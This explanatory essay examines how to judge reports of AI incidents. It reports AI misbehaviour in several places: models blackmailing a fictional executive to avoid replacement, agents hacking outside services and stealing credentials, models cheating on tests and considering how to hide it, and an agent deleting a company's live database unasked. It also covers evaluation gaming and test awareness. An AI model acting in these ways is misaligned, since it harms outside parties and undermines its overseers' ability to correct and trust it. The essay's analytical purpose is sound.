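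Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the event was real, then finds two independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if it was real as if it was not. These numbers are invented, but with them the odds rise to 10 × 10 = 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. A sceptic who started at 20 to 1 against would end at 5 to 1 in favour, or about 83%.

Multiplying the two tens is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that whatever might have faked the first would not also have produced the second. Suppose the first is a report by the victim and the second is a longer report that the victim wrote with the company's help. If the two had colluded on the first report, they would almost certainly have colluded on the second. After counting the first, the reader might therefore judge the second only 1.5 times as likely if the event was real as if it was faked.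 The undecided reader then reaches 15 to 1, about 94%, and the sceptic ends slightly below even odds. A news article that only repeats the first report has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged however many sites publish it.

Some of the evidence in the Hugging Face case depends on OpenAI. Hugging Face's detailed post-mortem from late July adds less than its length suggests, because OpenAI contributed to it (Fortune, 2026). METR's transcripts all came from OpenAI. The best two sources to compare are Hugging Face's first report, which it wrote before OpenAI got in touch, and METR's reading of the logs, because they rest on different companies' records.

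The evidence from the two companies would be worthless only if they had conspired from the beginning. Hugging Face would have had to mislead the police and its own users. OpenAI would have had to fabricate more than a thousand very long transcripts that agreed with one another and with the message board, then accept investigations by several states. Nobody has produced evidence of such a conspiracy, and neither company gained enough to explain one. The intrusion happened, and the evidence that OpenAI did not order it is nearly as strong.

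### Meta's disclosure in August

The same checks are less conclusive for Meta because less evidence is public. On 5 August, Meta launched Muse Code, an AI agent that writes software. The next day, the public learned that one of Meta's models had reached the internet during a security test and hacked an outside service. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told The Register that the timing meant either that it was a stunt or that Meta "wasn't paying enough attention during testing".

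Goller's two options leave out the press. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that The Information, a technology news site, broke the story and Meta then confirmed it, so Meta may not have chosen when it came out. Companies sometimes leak stories on purpose, but news of a model misbehaving when nobody was watching is a strange thing to leak the day after launching a coding agent, which customers buy to work unsupervised.

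The news came from a journalist, not a victim, and Meta's first response promised a full retrospective but contained no logs. Irregular, the company that ran the test, was an outside witness but not a neutral one, because it tests models for AI developers and was partly at fault for mistakenly giving the model internet access.

The incident probably happened, since Meta confirmed an unflattering report that it could have disputed. But Meta seems to have played it down. Its spokesperson said the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", which makes hacking a stranger's service sound routine. OODA Loop's *Meta AI Model Hacked Outside Company, Adding to Concerns Over Rogue Bots* adds that Meta attributed the model's internet access to a "misconfiguration" in a test by an outside company, which puts some of the blame on the contractor.

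When one company reports a problem and its competitors look for the same thing, their reports will arrive close together. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests. Some people found it suspicious that three AI companies made such disclosures within weeks of one another, but at least for Anthropic, this search explains the timing more simply than a joint campaign does.

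### Mythos and the argument that danger claims are advertising

Unlike the claims in the Hugging Face case, the best-known claims about Anthropic's Mythos model are about what it could do, not about something it did against Anthropic's wishes. Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of unfixed software flaws, including some in every major browser and operating system. The company did not release the model to the public, but shared it with selected security specialists through a programme called Project Glasswing.

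Inside Telecom's *Anthropic Chose to Use Mythos AI’s Infamy as Marketing Strategy* describes this as a sales technique. A company announces a powerful ability, stresses how dangerous it is, and presents its refusal to release the model as responsible behaviour. When the company calls the model too dangerous to release, it also tells customers and investors that the model is extraordinary, and few outsiders can test whether that is true. The article gives no evidence of what Anthropic intended, but the incentive it describes is real.

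That incentive would exist whether or not the model was dangerous. In the same article, Jameson O'Reilly, the hacker who found Moltbook's open database, called Mythos a real development that Anthropic was right to take seriously, but thought some of the claims mattered little for security in practice. The AI Security Institute's tests are better evidence than the company's announcement or its critics' suspicions. They show that Mythos 5 will sometimes attack real targets without permission, though they do not confirm the thousands of flaws.

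Separating the flattering parts of a company's account from the unflattering ones helps readers judge it. Alexander quotes a description of a test in which Mythos got onto the open internet and then, unasked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. A boast about the model's skill would not need to mention those posts. Readers can believe a company's admissions more readily than its boasts, although an admission can also be a boast, as "our model escaped" is.

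Other people's exaggerations are a separate problem. Straight Arrow quotes an Associated Press report from June that Mythos had "found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems". Some people wrongly took this to mean that the model had hacked the National Security Agency. The security analyst Shoshanna Cox replied that the agency's classified systems have no connection to outside networks, so Mythos would first have needed physical access to the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade.

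Finding a flaw in a system is different from breaking into it, and owners often ask people to look for flaws. Anyone who asked which victim had reported a break-in would have had good reason to doubt the NSA story. Straight Arrow published its own correction of the story, but then listed the June report among cases of "AI companies claiming" that their products had caused big hacks. The words it quotes come from a news agency and don't describe a hack. Anthropic is no more to blame for the false version than Facebook was for the 2017 headlines that said it had panicked.

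### Where OpenAI's account was spun

The four checks are little help in detecting spin, because a real break-in leaves the same logs and the same report from the victim whether the company describes it honestly or flatters itself. To find spin, a reader has to compare the company's first account with what came out later.

OpenAI said in its announcement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was misleading, as the table of dates shows. The internal alert came on 19 July, about a week after the attack peaked and three days after Hugging Face described it publicly. OpenAI had meanwhile contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. The statement may be literally true of the alert, but most readers would have concluded that OpenAI had caught its own agents.

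The announcement also described the test environment as "highly isolated", but Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that it appeared to be neither well sealed nor well monitored. In a separate post, OpenAI described newly added monitoring that looks at an agent's whole sequence of actions, which suggested to Casper that the company had been working without it. The "partnership" in the title also looked less comfortable within days, when Delangue publicly called for "radical transparency" and asked for the $100 million in computing.

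OpenAI made another mistake, probably unintentionally. It said the agents had been looking for the test's solutions, but METR found that they already had a way to produce them. OpenAI had described its findings as preliminary, and the mistake did not clearly help the company, because the correct version makes its models look more devious and no less capable.

The announcement was frank in parts. OpenAI admitted that it had turned off safeguards, that its models had stolen credentials and cheated, and that it needed better monitoring during tests. It later added unflattering facts and gave outside investigators more access than it had first promised. But Hutchins and Ceylan were still right about the announcement, which opened with the power of OpenAI's models and its cooperation with the victim. It left out how long OpenAI had failed to notice, which readers learned from later reports.

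The August report also had gaps. Forlini found it less technical than Hugging Face's post-mortem, with no code and none of the messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. It also left out the exact prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. METR's summary of the instructions partly fills that gap, but the full wording would let outsiders judge for themselves how far the test had encouraged the agents to attack.

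## Judging misbehaviour produced in a test

In a provoked episode, testers deliberately encourage the behaviour they are looking for. Models rarely do anything dramatic when given ordinary requests. To find dangerous tendencies before customers do, researchers write situations in which misbehaving would be advantageous, and revise them until a model misbehaves. This is a form of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The results hold only under particular conditions, which headlines often leave out.

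### The blackmail study

The best-known case began in May 2025, when Anthropic published a safety report on its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model had threatened to expose an engineer's affair in order to avoid being replaced. A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described a larger version of the test, with 16 models from several companies.

Each model played Alex, an agent that handled email at Summit Bridge, a fictional company, and could send messages without approval. In the main version, the researchers instructed Alex to serve American interests. The company's emails showed that management now preferred a global outlook, and that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to wipe Alex that afternoon and install a model with the opposite goals. They also showed that Johnson was having an affair.

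The researchers also closed off the harmless alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that any successor would make the same decision.

In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 worked through the inbox on a real computer, weighed five options and sent Johnson a veiled threat. This was too slow to repeat hundreds of times, so for the comparison the researchers supplied the emails as text and ran each model 100 times. They also tested the threat of replacement without a conflicting goal. In that version, they gave the model no goal to defend and said that its successor had the same priorities. These are some of the blackmail rates:

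| Model | Threat and conflicting goal | Threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone in the control condition, which had neither a threat nor a conflicting goal, so knowing about the affair was not enough to cause blackmail. For GPT-4.1, the threat of replacement was not enough either. That result fits badly with the popular idea that these models blackmail people to save their own lives, though Claude Opus 4's behaviour fits it better.

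### From the study to the headline

The page title of Harvey's *When AI Goes Rogue* (2025), on eWeek, is "Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be". "All" is barely defensible, because Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed in 12% of runs after the researchers added a little to its prompt. But "will" is wrong for the four models that blackmailed in 15% of runs or fewer.

Fortune's headline for Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, was more careful because it presented 96% as a maximum. The article explained that the tests forced a choice, but someone who read only the headline would not have learned this, or that the company was fictional. In May, Fortune (2025) had opened its story on the earlier test by reporting that the model "often resorts to blackmail", and mentioned the fictional scenario in the next paragraph.

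The full headline of Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* goes further, saying that the chatbot will "let you die". That claim comes from a separate scenario in which Johnson is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model can cancel the emergency alert. Seven of the ten models cancelled it in more than half of their runs. Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived". The models were acting as agents with control over a company's alarms, although the headline also suggests a danger to people who are rude to chatbots.

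Anthropic is partly responsible for the exaggeration. The first chart in its post shows five models, all with rates of 79% or more, and readers have to scroll a long way to find the low scorers. Even *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a defence of the study on the forum LessWrong, wrongly puts every model above 80%.

Television coverage exaggerated the story further. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, as saying that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". But in the blackmail test, the researchers had given the models the emails.

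### The charge of theatre

The expert in that headline is David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. About a year after the study, he told the channel that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result". In his view, they had left blackmail as the only logical outcome, so the model was following a form of instruction rather than scheming. He called the study irresponsible and said nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

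Sacks is right that Anthropic engineered the result. Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers kept changing the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. But no prompt told the models to blackmail anyone, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 37% of runs even when told not to use personal affairs as leverage. Blackmail wasn't the only logical outcome either, since the model could have let its replacement go ahead. The prompts also led Gemini 2.5 Flash to blackmail, although nobody had tuned them for it.

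The best evidence for the charge that the scenario was theatre comes from inside Anthropic. A member of the company's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the team wanted an example "visceral enough to land with people" that it could take to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). That helps explain why the scenario has an adulterous executive and a deadline. It means that readers should not treat the scenario as typical, but it doesn't cast doubt on the counts, which anyone can check by running the published code.

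### Lessons from a Chimp

In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published a more careful criticism, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). It compares research on AI scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected such moments without working out how often they would happen by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs.

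Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in a famous story about OpenAI's model GPT-4. The model supposedly hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would agree. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit, and a researcher did the browsing because the model couldn't. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a researcher also hinted at the lie.

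They also object that many studies lack proper controls. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning to governments, though it is what anyone would expect of a model that follows instructions. A frightening cover story can also make ordinary behaviour look worse. Nobody would be alarmed if a model wavered because its instructions favoured one dessert and it then learned that another was better. The same wavering looks like a fight for survival when the conflict is between finishing a task and shutting down.

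Their third complaint is about loaded language, and they single out Anthropic's statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to hurt anyone after the show. They want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

The complaint about controls applies only partly to the blackmail study, which had a control condition. The control shows that the threat and the goal caused the blackmail. But removing the threat and the goal also removed most of the plot, so the comparison cannot show whether a model was defending its goal or finishing a story with an obvious ending. Anthropic conceded that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect, where the model may have been inclined to use every detail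 it was given.

### What the researchers reply

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that such tests are meant to find out whether a behaviour exists and what brings it on, and that its frequency in normal use is a different matter. A simple formula separates the two:

*rate in use* = *how often the situation arises* × *how often the model misbehaves in it*

The blackmail study measured only how often models resorted to blackmail once they were in the Summit Bridge scenario. Suppose, as an illustration, that one real email session in a million resembled that scenario. At Claude Opus 4's rate of 96%, about one session in a million would end in blackmail. An office manager could reasonably ignore that risk, but a company whose agents handled a hundred million sessions would expect 96 cases.

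Anthropic also argues that realistic tests might produce more blackmail. In 500 further runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test. This counts against the view that it was only playing along with its examiners. But the model sorted the runs itself, and whatever led it to call a scenario real may also have made it more likely to blackmail. Anthropic warns that the model's written reasoning may not reflect what it "truly believes".

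### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's later research partly supports the critics' view that the model was playing a role. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude had read the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as its training data had taught it to expect an AI to act in such stories. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with little about acting as an agent. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

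Role-play explains the behaviour but doesn't make it harmless. An agent with access to a real mailbox could send a real threat while playing a part. The Next Web (2026) made the same point. It also reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the test.

Those zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models without this training. Sonnet 4.5 may also have recognised the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026) report that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of knowing that it was in a test.

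The newer work also includes better controls. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had obeyed its operator. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74.4% of calls when told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, compared with 3.3% when told that the opposite label would be penalised. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both conditions, so a tendency to act dramatically can't easily explain the difference.

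Real incidents have weakened Sacks's claim that nothing similar happens outside the laboratory. MJ Rathbun had already published its attack on Scott Shambaugh when Sacks made the claim. Lynch and colleagues treat the attack as a real-world warning sign, although the agent's operator may have played a larger part than he or she admitted. The Hugging Face intrusion followed in July. In both cases, agents met an obstacle to a task and harmed somebody outside the task. Neither case involved blackmail, and there is no good evidence in either that an agent was trying to avoid replacement. The study's finding about conflicting goals has therefore held up better than its finding about self-preservation, which made the headlines. We cannot estimate from any incident so far how often an ordinary office agent would do what Alex did.

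### Four questions to ask about a test

**Was the set-up published?** Without the prompts, a reader can't tell what the researchers suggested to the model. The TaskRabbit story does not meet this standard. Anthropic released the code for the blackmail study, and most of the criticisms above rely on details it disclosed.

**Was there a control condition?** The best control changes only one thing, as the labelling experiment did. A control that removes the whole dramatic situation is still useful, but it leaves more possible explanations for any difference in behaviour.

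**How often did the behaviour occur?** A single transcript shows only that a behaviour can happen. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an AI training run in 11 of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is wide, from about 34% to 74%. Ten other models never did it in 20 attempts each, but any one of them could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures because they tested some models more than others while developing the scenario.

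**Has anyone reproduced it?** Rerunning the same code can show that the result wasn't made up or a fluke, but it will also reproduce any flaw in the scenario. A similar result from a different team using a different scenario is stronger evidence. The 2026 follow-up partly meets that standard. It used new scenarios, and one of its five authors was from the AI Security Institute, but two work at Anthropic and the lead author did the work on an Anthropic fellowship.

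### Why disclosure matters

A provoked episode and a directed one can produce the same screenshot of a threatening message, but they differ in what the audience learns about how the message was produced. Anthropic stated in its post that the company and the people were fictional, that the researchers had blocked the alternatives, and that it knew of no such case in real use. If it had released only the threat to Johnson and let people think a customer's agent had written it, the study would have been a stunt, even though the model generated every word.

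Disclosure doesn't protect people who see only the headline. Goldman (2025) argues in the full headline of *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that the public also deserves "to understand what it means". A laboratory can help by putting the set-up in the same sentence as the result, as in "In a fictional company where we had blocked the alternatives, the model chose blackmail in 96 of 100 runs". That sentence is still alarming, but it is much harder to misquote.

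## Saying who is responsible

The wording of a report also affects whom its readers blame. A headline such as "AI agent goes rogue" has software as its subject and mentions no person or company. A reader doesn't learn from it who set up the agent, what they asked it to do or what they gave it access to.

### The dispute over "rogue"

Critics of the word "rogue" mostly object that it shifts responsibility from a company to its product. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, argues that such language suits AI companies because people who think an agent acts autonomously will expect less of its builders. He quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each blame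 somebody else.

Higgins goes further and denies that AI can act independently at all. His main example is a set of incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which its agents had got into Australian and US government databases during the previous few months. According to a New York Times report he quotes, the agents turned to hacking when they struggled to collect fairly mundane data from websites. Higgins infers that OpenAI had not forbidden hacking and wanted to see whether the agents would try it. His evidence is thin and comes largely from a post in which Sam Altman mentioned a review of the agents' "use of internet access". OpenAI may also have failed to forbid hacking out of carelessness, because nobody thought of it.

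The most powerful critic is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes his remarks at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September. He said companies had announced that their agents "broke loose", but that audit trails showed "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

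Ferguson's factual claim is wrong about the best-documented case. OpenAI had assigned its agents hacking problems, but METR found that many joined the attack on Hugging Face after noting that it was outside their task.

In his reply in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that the AI was, in a sense, doing what it was told, but argues that misalignment was always going to look like this. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible also follows its instruction, and it kills everyone by turning the whole world into paperclips.

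Alexander explains how a real model might come to behave this way. Developers first train it to predict text, which mostly teaches it to imitate people. To make it useful as an agent, they then train it on tasks such as coding and hacking, and reward it for succeeding. He expects this second stage to produce models that try to succeed in ways their developers never intended. He also cites a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model came across the answer key. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words showed it considering how to hide what it had done. If the translation is accurate, a model can recognise that it is breaking the rules and carry on.

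Ferguson is mostly asking who should be liable for the harm, while Alexander is mostly asking why the software did it. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite without having ordered it, but still needs to know that the dog bites. If a person told an agent to hack a website, the remedy is to stop giving that order, but if the agent did it unasked, better instructions may not be enough.

A writer can therefore show why an incident is worrying without using the word "rogue", as Moody does. He describes how OpenAI's agents, on the German wiki they took over, created an account whose name looked identical to an administrator's because it used a Cyrillic "е" in place of the Latin letter. But a report that avoids the word and also leaves out that nobody requested the action would mislead readers by understating how much the agents did on their own.

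### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

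The agent found that a login credential did not match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an API token, a key that lets a program act on an account, which it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it also allowed deleting data. A single request deleted the live database along with its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

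When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it produced the "confession" in his title, a list of rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of what happened during those nine seconds, because the model wrote it afterwards and a user who demands an explanation for a disaster is likely to get an apology. One of the listed rules forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and the request to Railway was not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's obvious purpose but not its literal wording.

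Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway held further backups elsewhere and restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane. By then, PocketOS's customers had spent a Saturday serving people whose bookings they couldn't see, while Crane helped them reconstruct the records from payments, calendars and emails.

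Both companies had reasons to blame somebody else. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and had contacted lawyers. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions to call an old part of Railway's system, which lacked the usual delay before deletion. He was blaming the customer's software, although the token's permissions and the missing delay were both part of Railway's design. Railway also turned the accident, which was real, into an advertisement. Within days, it published a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab called *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Guardrails is the name of a Railway product.

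At least four companies could have prevented the deletion:

| Company | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The task, the files the agent could read, its own backups | Kept the token out of reach and a backup with another provider |
| Cursor's maker | The software that carries out the agent's commands | Required approval before a destructive command |
| Railway | The token's permissions and the deletion process | Limited the token and delayed the deletion |
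| Anthropic | The model | Trained it to ask before deleting anything |

In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. Written rules only influence what a model is likely to do, whereas an access token without delete permission stops it from deleting a database whatever it tries. The companies that controlled access therefore had the surest way to prevent the deletion.

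Leib's headline has a "rogue" agent that "went haywire" at an unnamed tech company. A better headline would name the action, the permissions, the instruction and the responsible party:

> On a routine task, PocketOS's AI agent used an all-access key to delete the company's live database

The article's first sentence could then add that nobody had asked for the deletion and that Railway's system had carried it out without confirmation. The AI Incident Database uses similar wording and lists PocketOS as the deployer. Writers also need to identify each company's role correctly. Leib's article wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, which would make Railway responsible for the agent as well as the storage.

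The choice of words can also affect policy. Thinking Aides' *Controller Error* argues that stories about rogue AI lead to demands for limits on what AI can do, while stories about careless operators lead to demands for liability rules. The PocketOS case gives some support to both demands, because the agent took a drastic step without being asked and several companies had made that step easy.

### Harm that nobody ordered

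Ferguson's hammer fits a directed episode, but it fits PocketOS badly, because nobody there was trying to hit anything.

US hacking law has the same difficulty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents for this reason. A company that can show it never told its agent to break in may therefore have a defence. Treating the agent as only a tool does not remove that defence, because liability depends on what the tool's owner intended.

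Negligence law avoids the problem because it does not require intent. A court asks whether the company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused the harm. Railway's all-powerful tokens would matter much more to the court than whether the agent "decided" anything. But US courts often reject negligence claims when the loss is purely financial, and a software contract may cap what the supplier owes.

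Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. Experts warn that existing law may not cover rogue agents, and members of Congress are drafting bills. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes an industry-wide investigation of possible dangers to consumers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC is also investigating METR, the nonprofit that examined OpenAI's logs.

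Zweifel-Keegan thinks that Ferguson's remarks about audit trails have in effect set a federal standard. Under that standard, companies defending themselves would need records of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. Brinsa is rightly more cautious, because no statute, rule or court decision yet backs the remarks. If companies kept such records, the records could also settle many arguments about staged episodes.

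### False claims of autonomy

The law is much clearer about companies that lie about what their AI can do. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under FTC policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Advertisers must also have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. A company that advertises that its agent did a job alone, when its staff did the work, is making an ordinary false claim about a product.

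Lawyers call it AI washing when a company makes false or exaggerated claims that its product uses AI or works without people. In September 2024, the FTC brought a case against DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer" but had not tested whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. The same day, the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, supported the first case and dissented from the second. Brinsa explains that Ferguson thought a company should answer for its customers' deception only if it knew, or had reason to know, that they would break the law. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman. Under his approach, a company faces more legal risk if it lies about its own agent than if its software helps other people fake things.

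The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deals with lies to investors. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a memorandum from a law firm that defends companies in such cases, argues that the SEC is applying old fraud law to a new industry. Labaton's *The Rise of AI Washing*, from a firm that represents investors, lists several of the same cases. The main ones before Nate, together with DoNotPay, ended as follows:

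| Company | What it claimed | What the regulator found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser | Its AI could predict which companies would "make it big" | It did not have the AI abilities it advertised | Settled in March 2024; $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claims were false and misleading | Settled in March 2024; $175,000 |
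| Kubient, advertising technology | Its AI had caught far more advertising fraud than rival products | There was no actual data behind the result | Former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case; a year and a day in prison |
| Presto, restaurant technology | Its voice AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Cease-and-desist order in January 2025; no fine |
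| DoNotPay, legal services | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had not tested the claim | Settled; $193,000; final order in February 2025 |

Presto is the closest parallel to a staged agent story, because customers thought they were talking to a machine when workers elsewhere were handling much of the conversation. The fines are small compared with what a successful start-up can raise, so they rarely determine by themselves whether a stunt is profitable. Investors can also sue, and Quinn Emanuel cites a count of 16 class actions over AI claims in 2025, up from seven in 2023.

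### The Nate prosecution

The case against Albert Saniger could bring a much heavier penalty. Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app advertised as able to complete a purchase on any website with a single tap. If a user chose a pair of trainers, for example, the app's AI would supposedly pick the size, enter the address and pay. Saniger told investors that Nate could do this "without human intervention", except in unusual cases, and claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%.

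Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero". *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the announcement of the charges by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre who completed the purchases by hand. Saniger had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists, but the AI never completed purchases consistently. He allegedly restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the automation rate, and told employees it was a trade secret. According to Quinn Emanuel's account of the charges, he also gave investors' orders priority so that the app would seem to work smoothly. He had dismissed competitors' products as "dumb bots", but in autumn 2021 he directed engineers to build simple bots to help with the purchases.

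Prosecutors say he raised more than $40 million, and the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) puts the figure at more than $42 million. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. In a parallel civil case, the SEC wants him to give up his gains, pay a penalty and accept a ban on running public companies. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that he pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was released on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. The criminal court scheduled a status conference for 5 November 2026. These are still allegations, and the law presumes him innocent.

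Quinn Emanuel calls the Nate case the first of its kind to head towards trial. The companies that settled with the SEC neither admitted nor denied its findings, so courts have had little chance to decide how far liability for AI washing extends. The Nate case may not do much to settle that question, because Saniger allegedly gave investors a number that didn't match the one on his own dashboard. A founder who says only that an agent is "autonomous" is harder to prosecute, since autonomy is a matter of degree.

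### Undisclosed payments

A stunt can break the law even if it makes no false claim about a product. The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how Section 5 applies to people who promote things for money. An endorser must clearly disclose any connection to the seller that the audience would not expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. Such connections include payment, free products, a job with the company and family ties. Both the endorser and the advertiser can be liable. Since October 2024, a separate FTC rule has banned fake reviews and the purchase of fake followers, with fines that can exceed $50,000 per violation.

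An influencer who took $1,146.12 for a post about the supposed OpenAI advertisement would have had to disclose the payment. It is less clear how the FTC's guides apply to Eudaemon_0, the Moltbook agent that recommended its owner's messaging app. The owner's connection to the app would matter to readers, and having software write the recommendation would hardly exempt him from the rules. Moltbook showed his X handle on the agent's profile, which is arguably disclosure, but the FTC would probably find it insufficient because a reader had to visit two profiles to discover the connection.

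European rules are stricter about hidden sellers. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, whether or not they changed anyone's decision. A business may not pay for editorial coverage to promote a product without disclosing the payment, and may not falsely suggest that it is acting for non-commercial reasons. The UK has similar bans. Since April 2025, its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them, without going to court.

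The newest European rules are less useful for establishing who is responsible. The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and to label deepfakes. These duties address machines that pass for people, but many rogue-agent stunts make a person's decision look like a machine's. In the United States, the FTC took comments until 31 July on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) attacks the proposal as an attempt to police chatbots' answers. Because the policy concerns answers, it would not cover who wrote an agent's manifesto.

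### Stunts the rules probably don't reach

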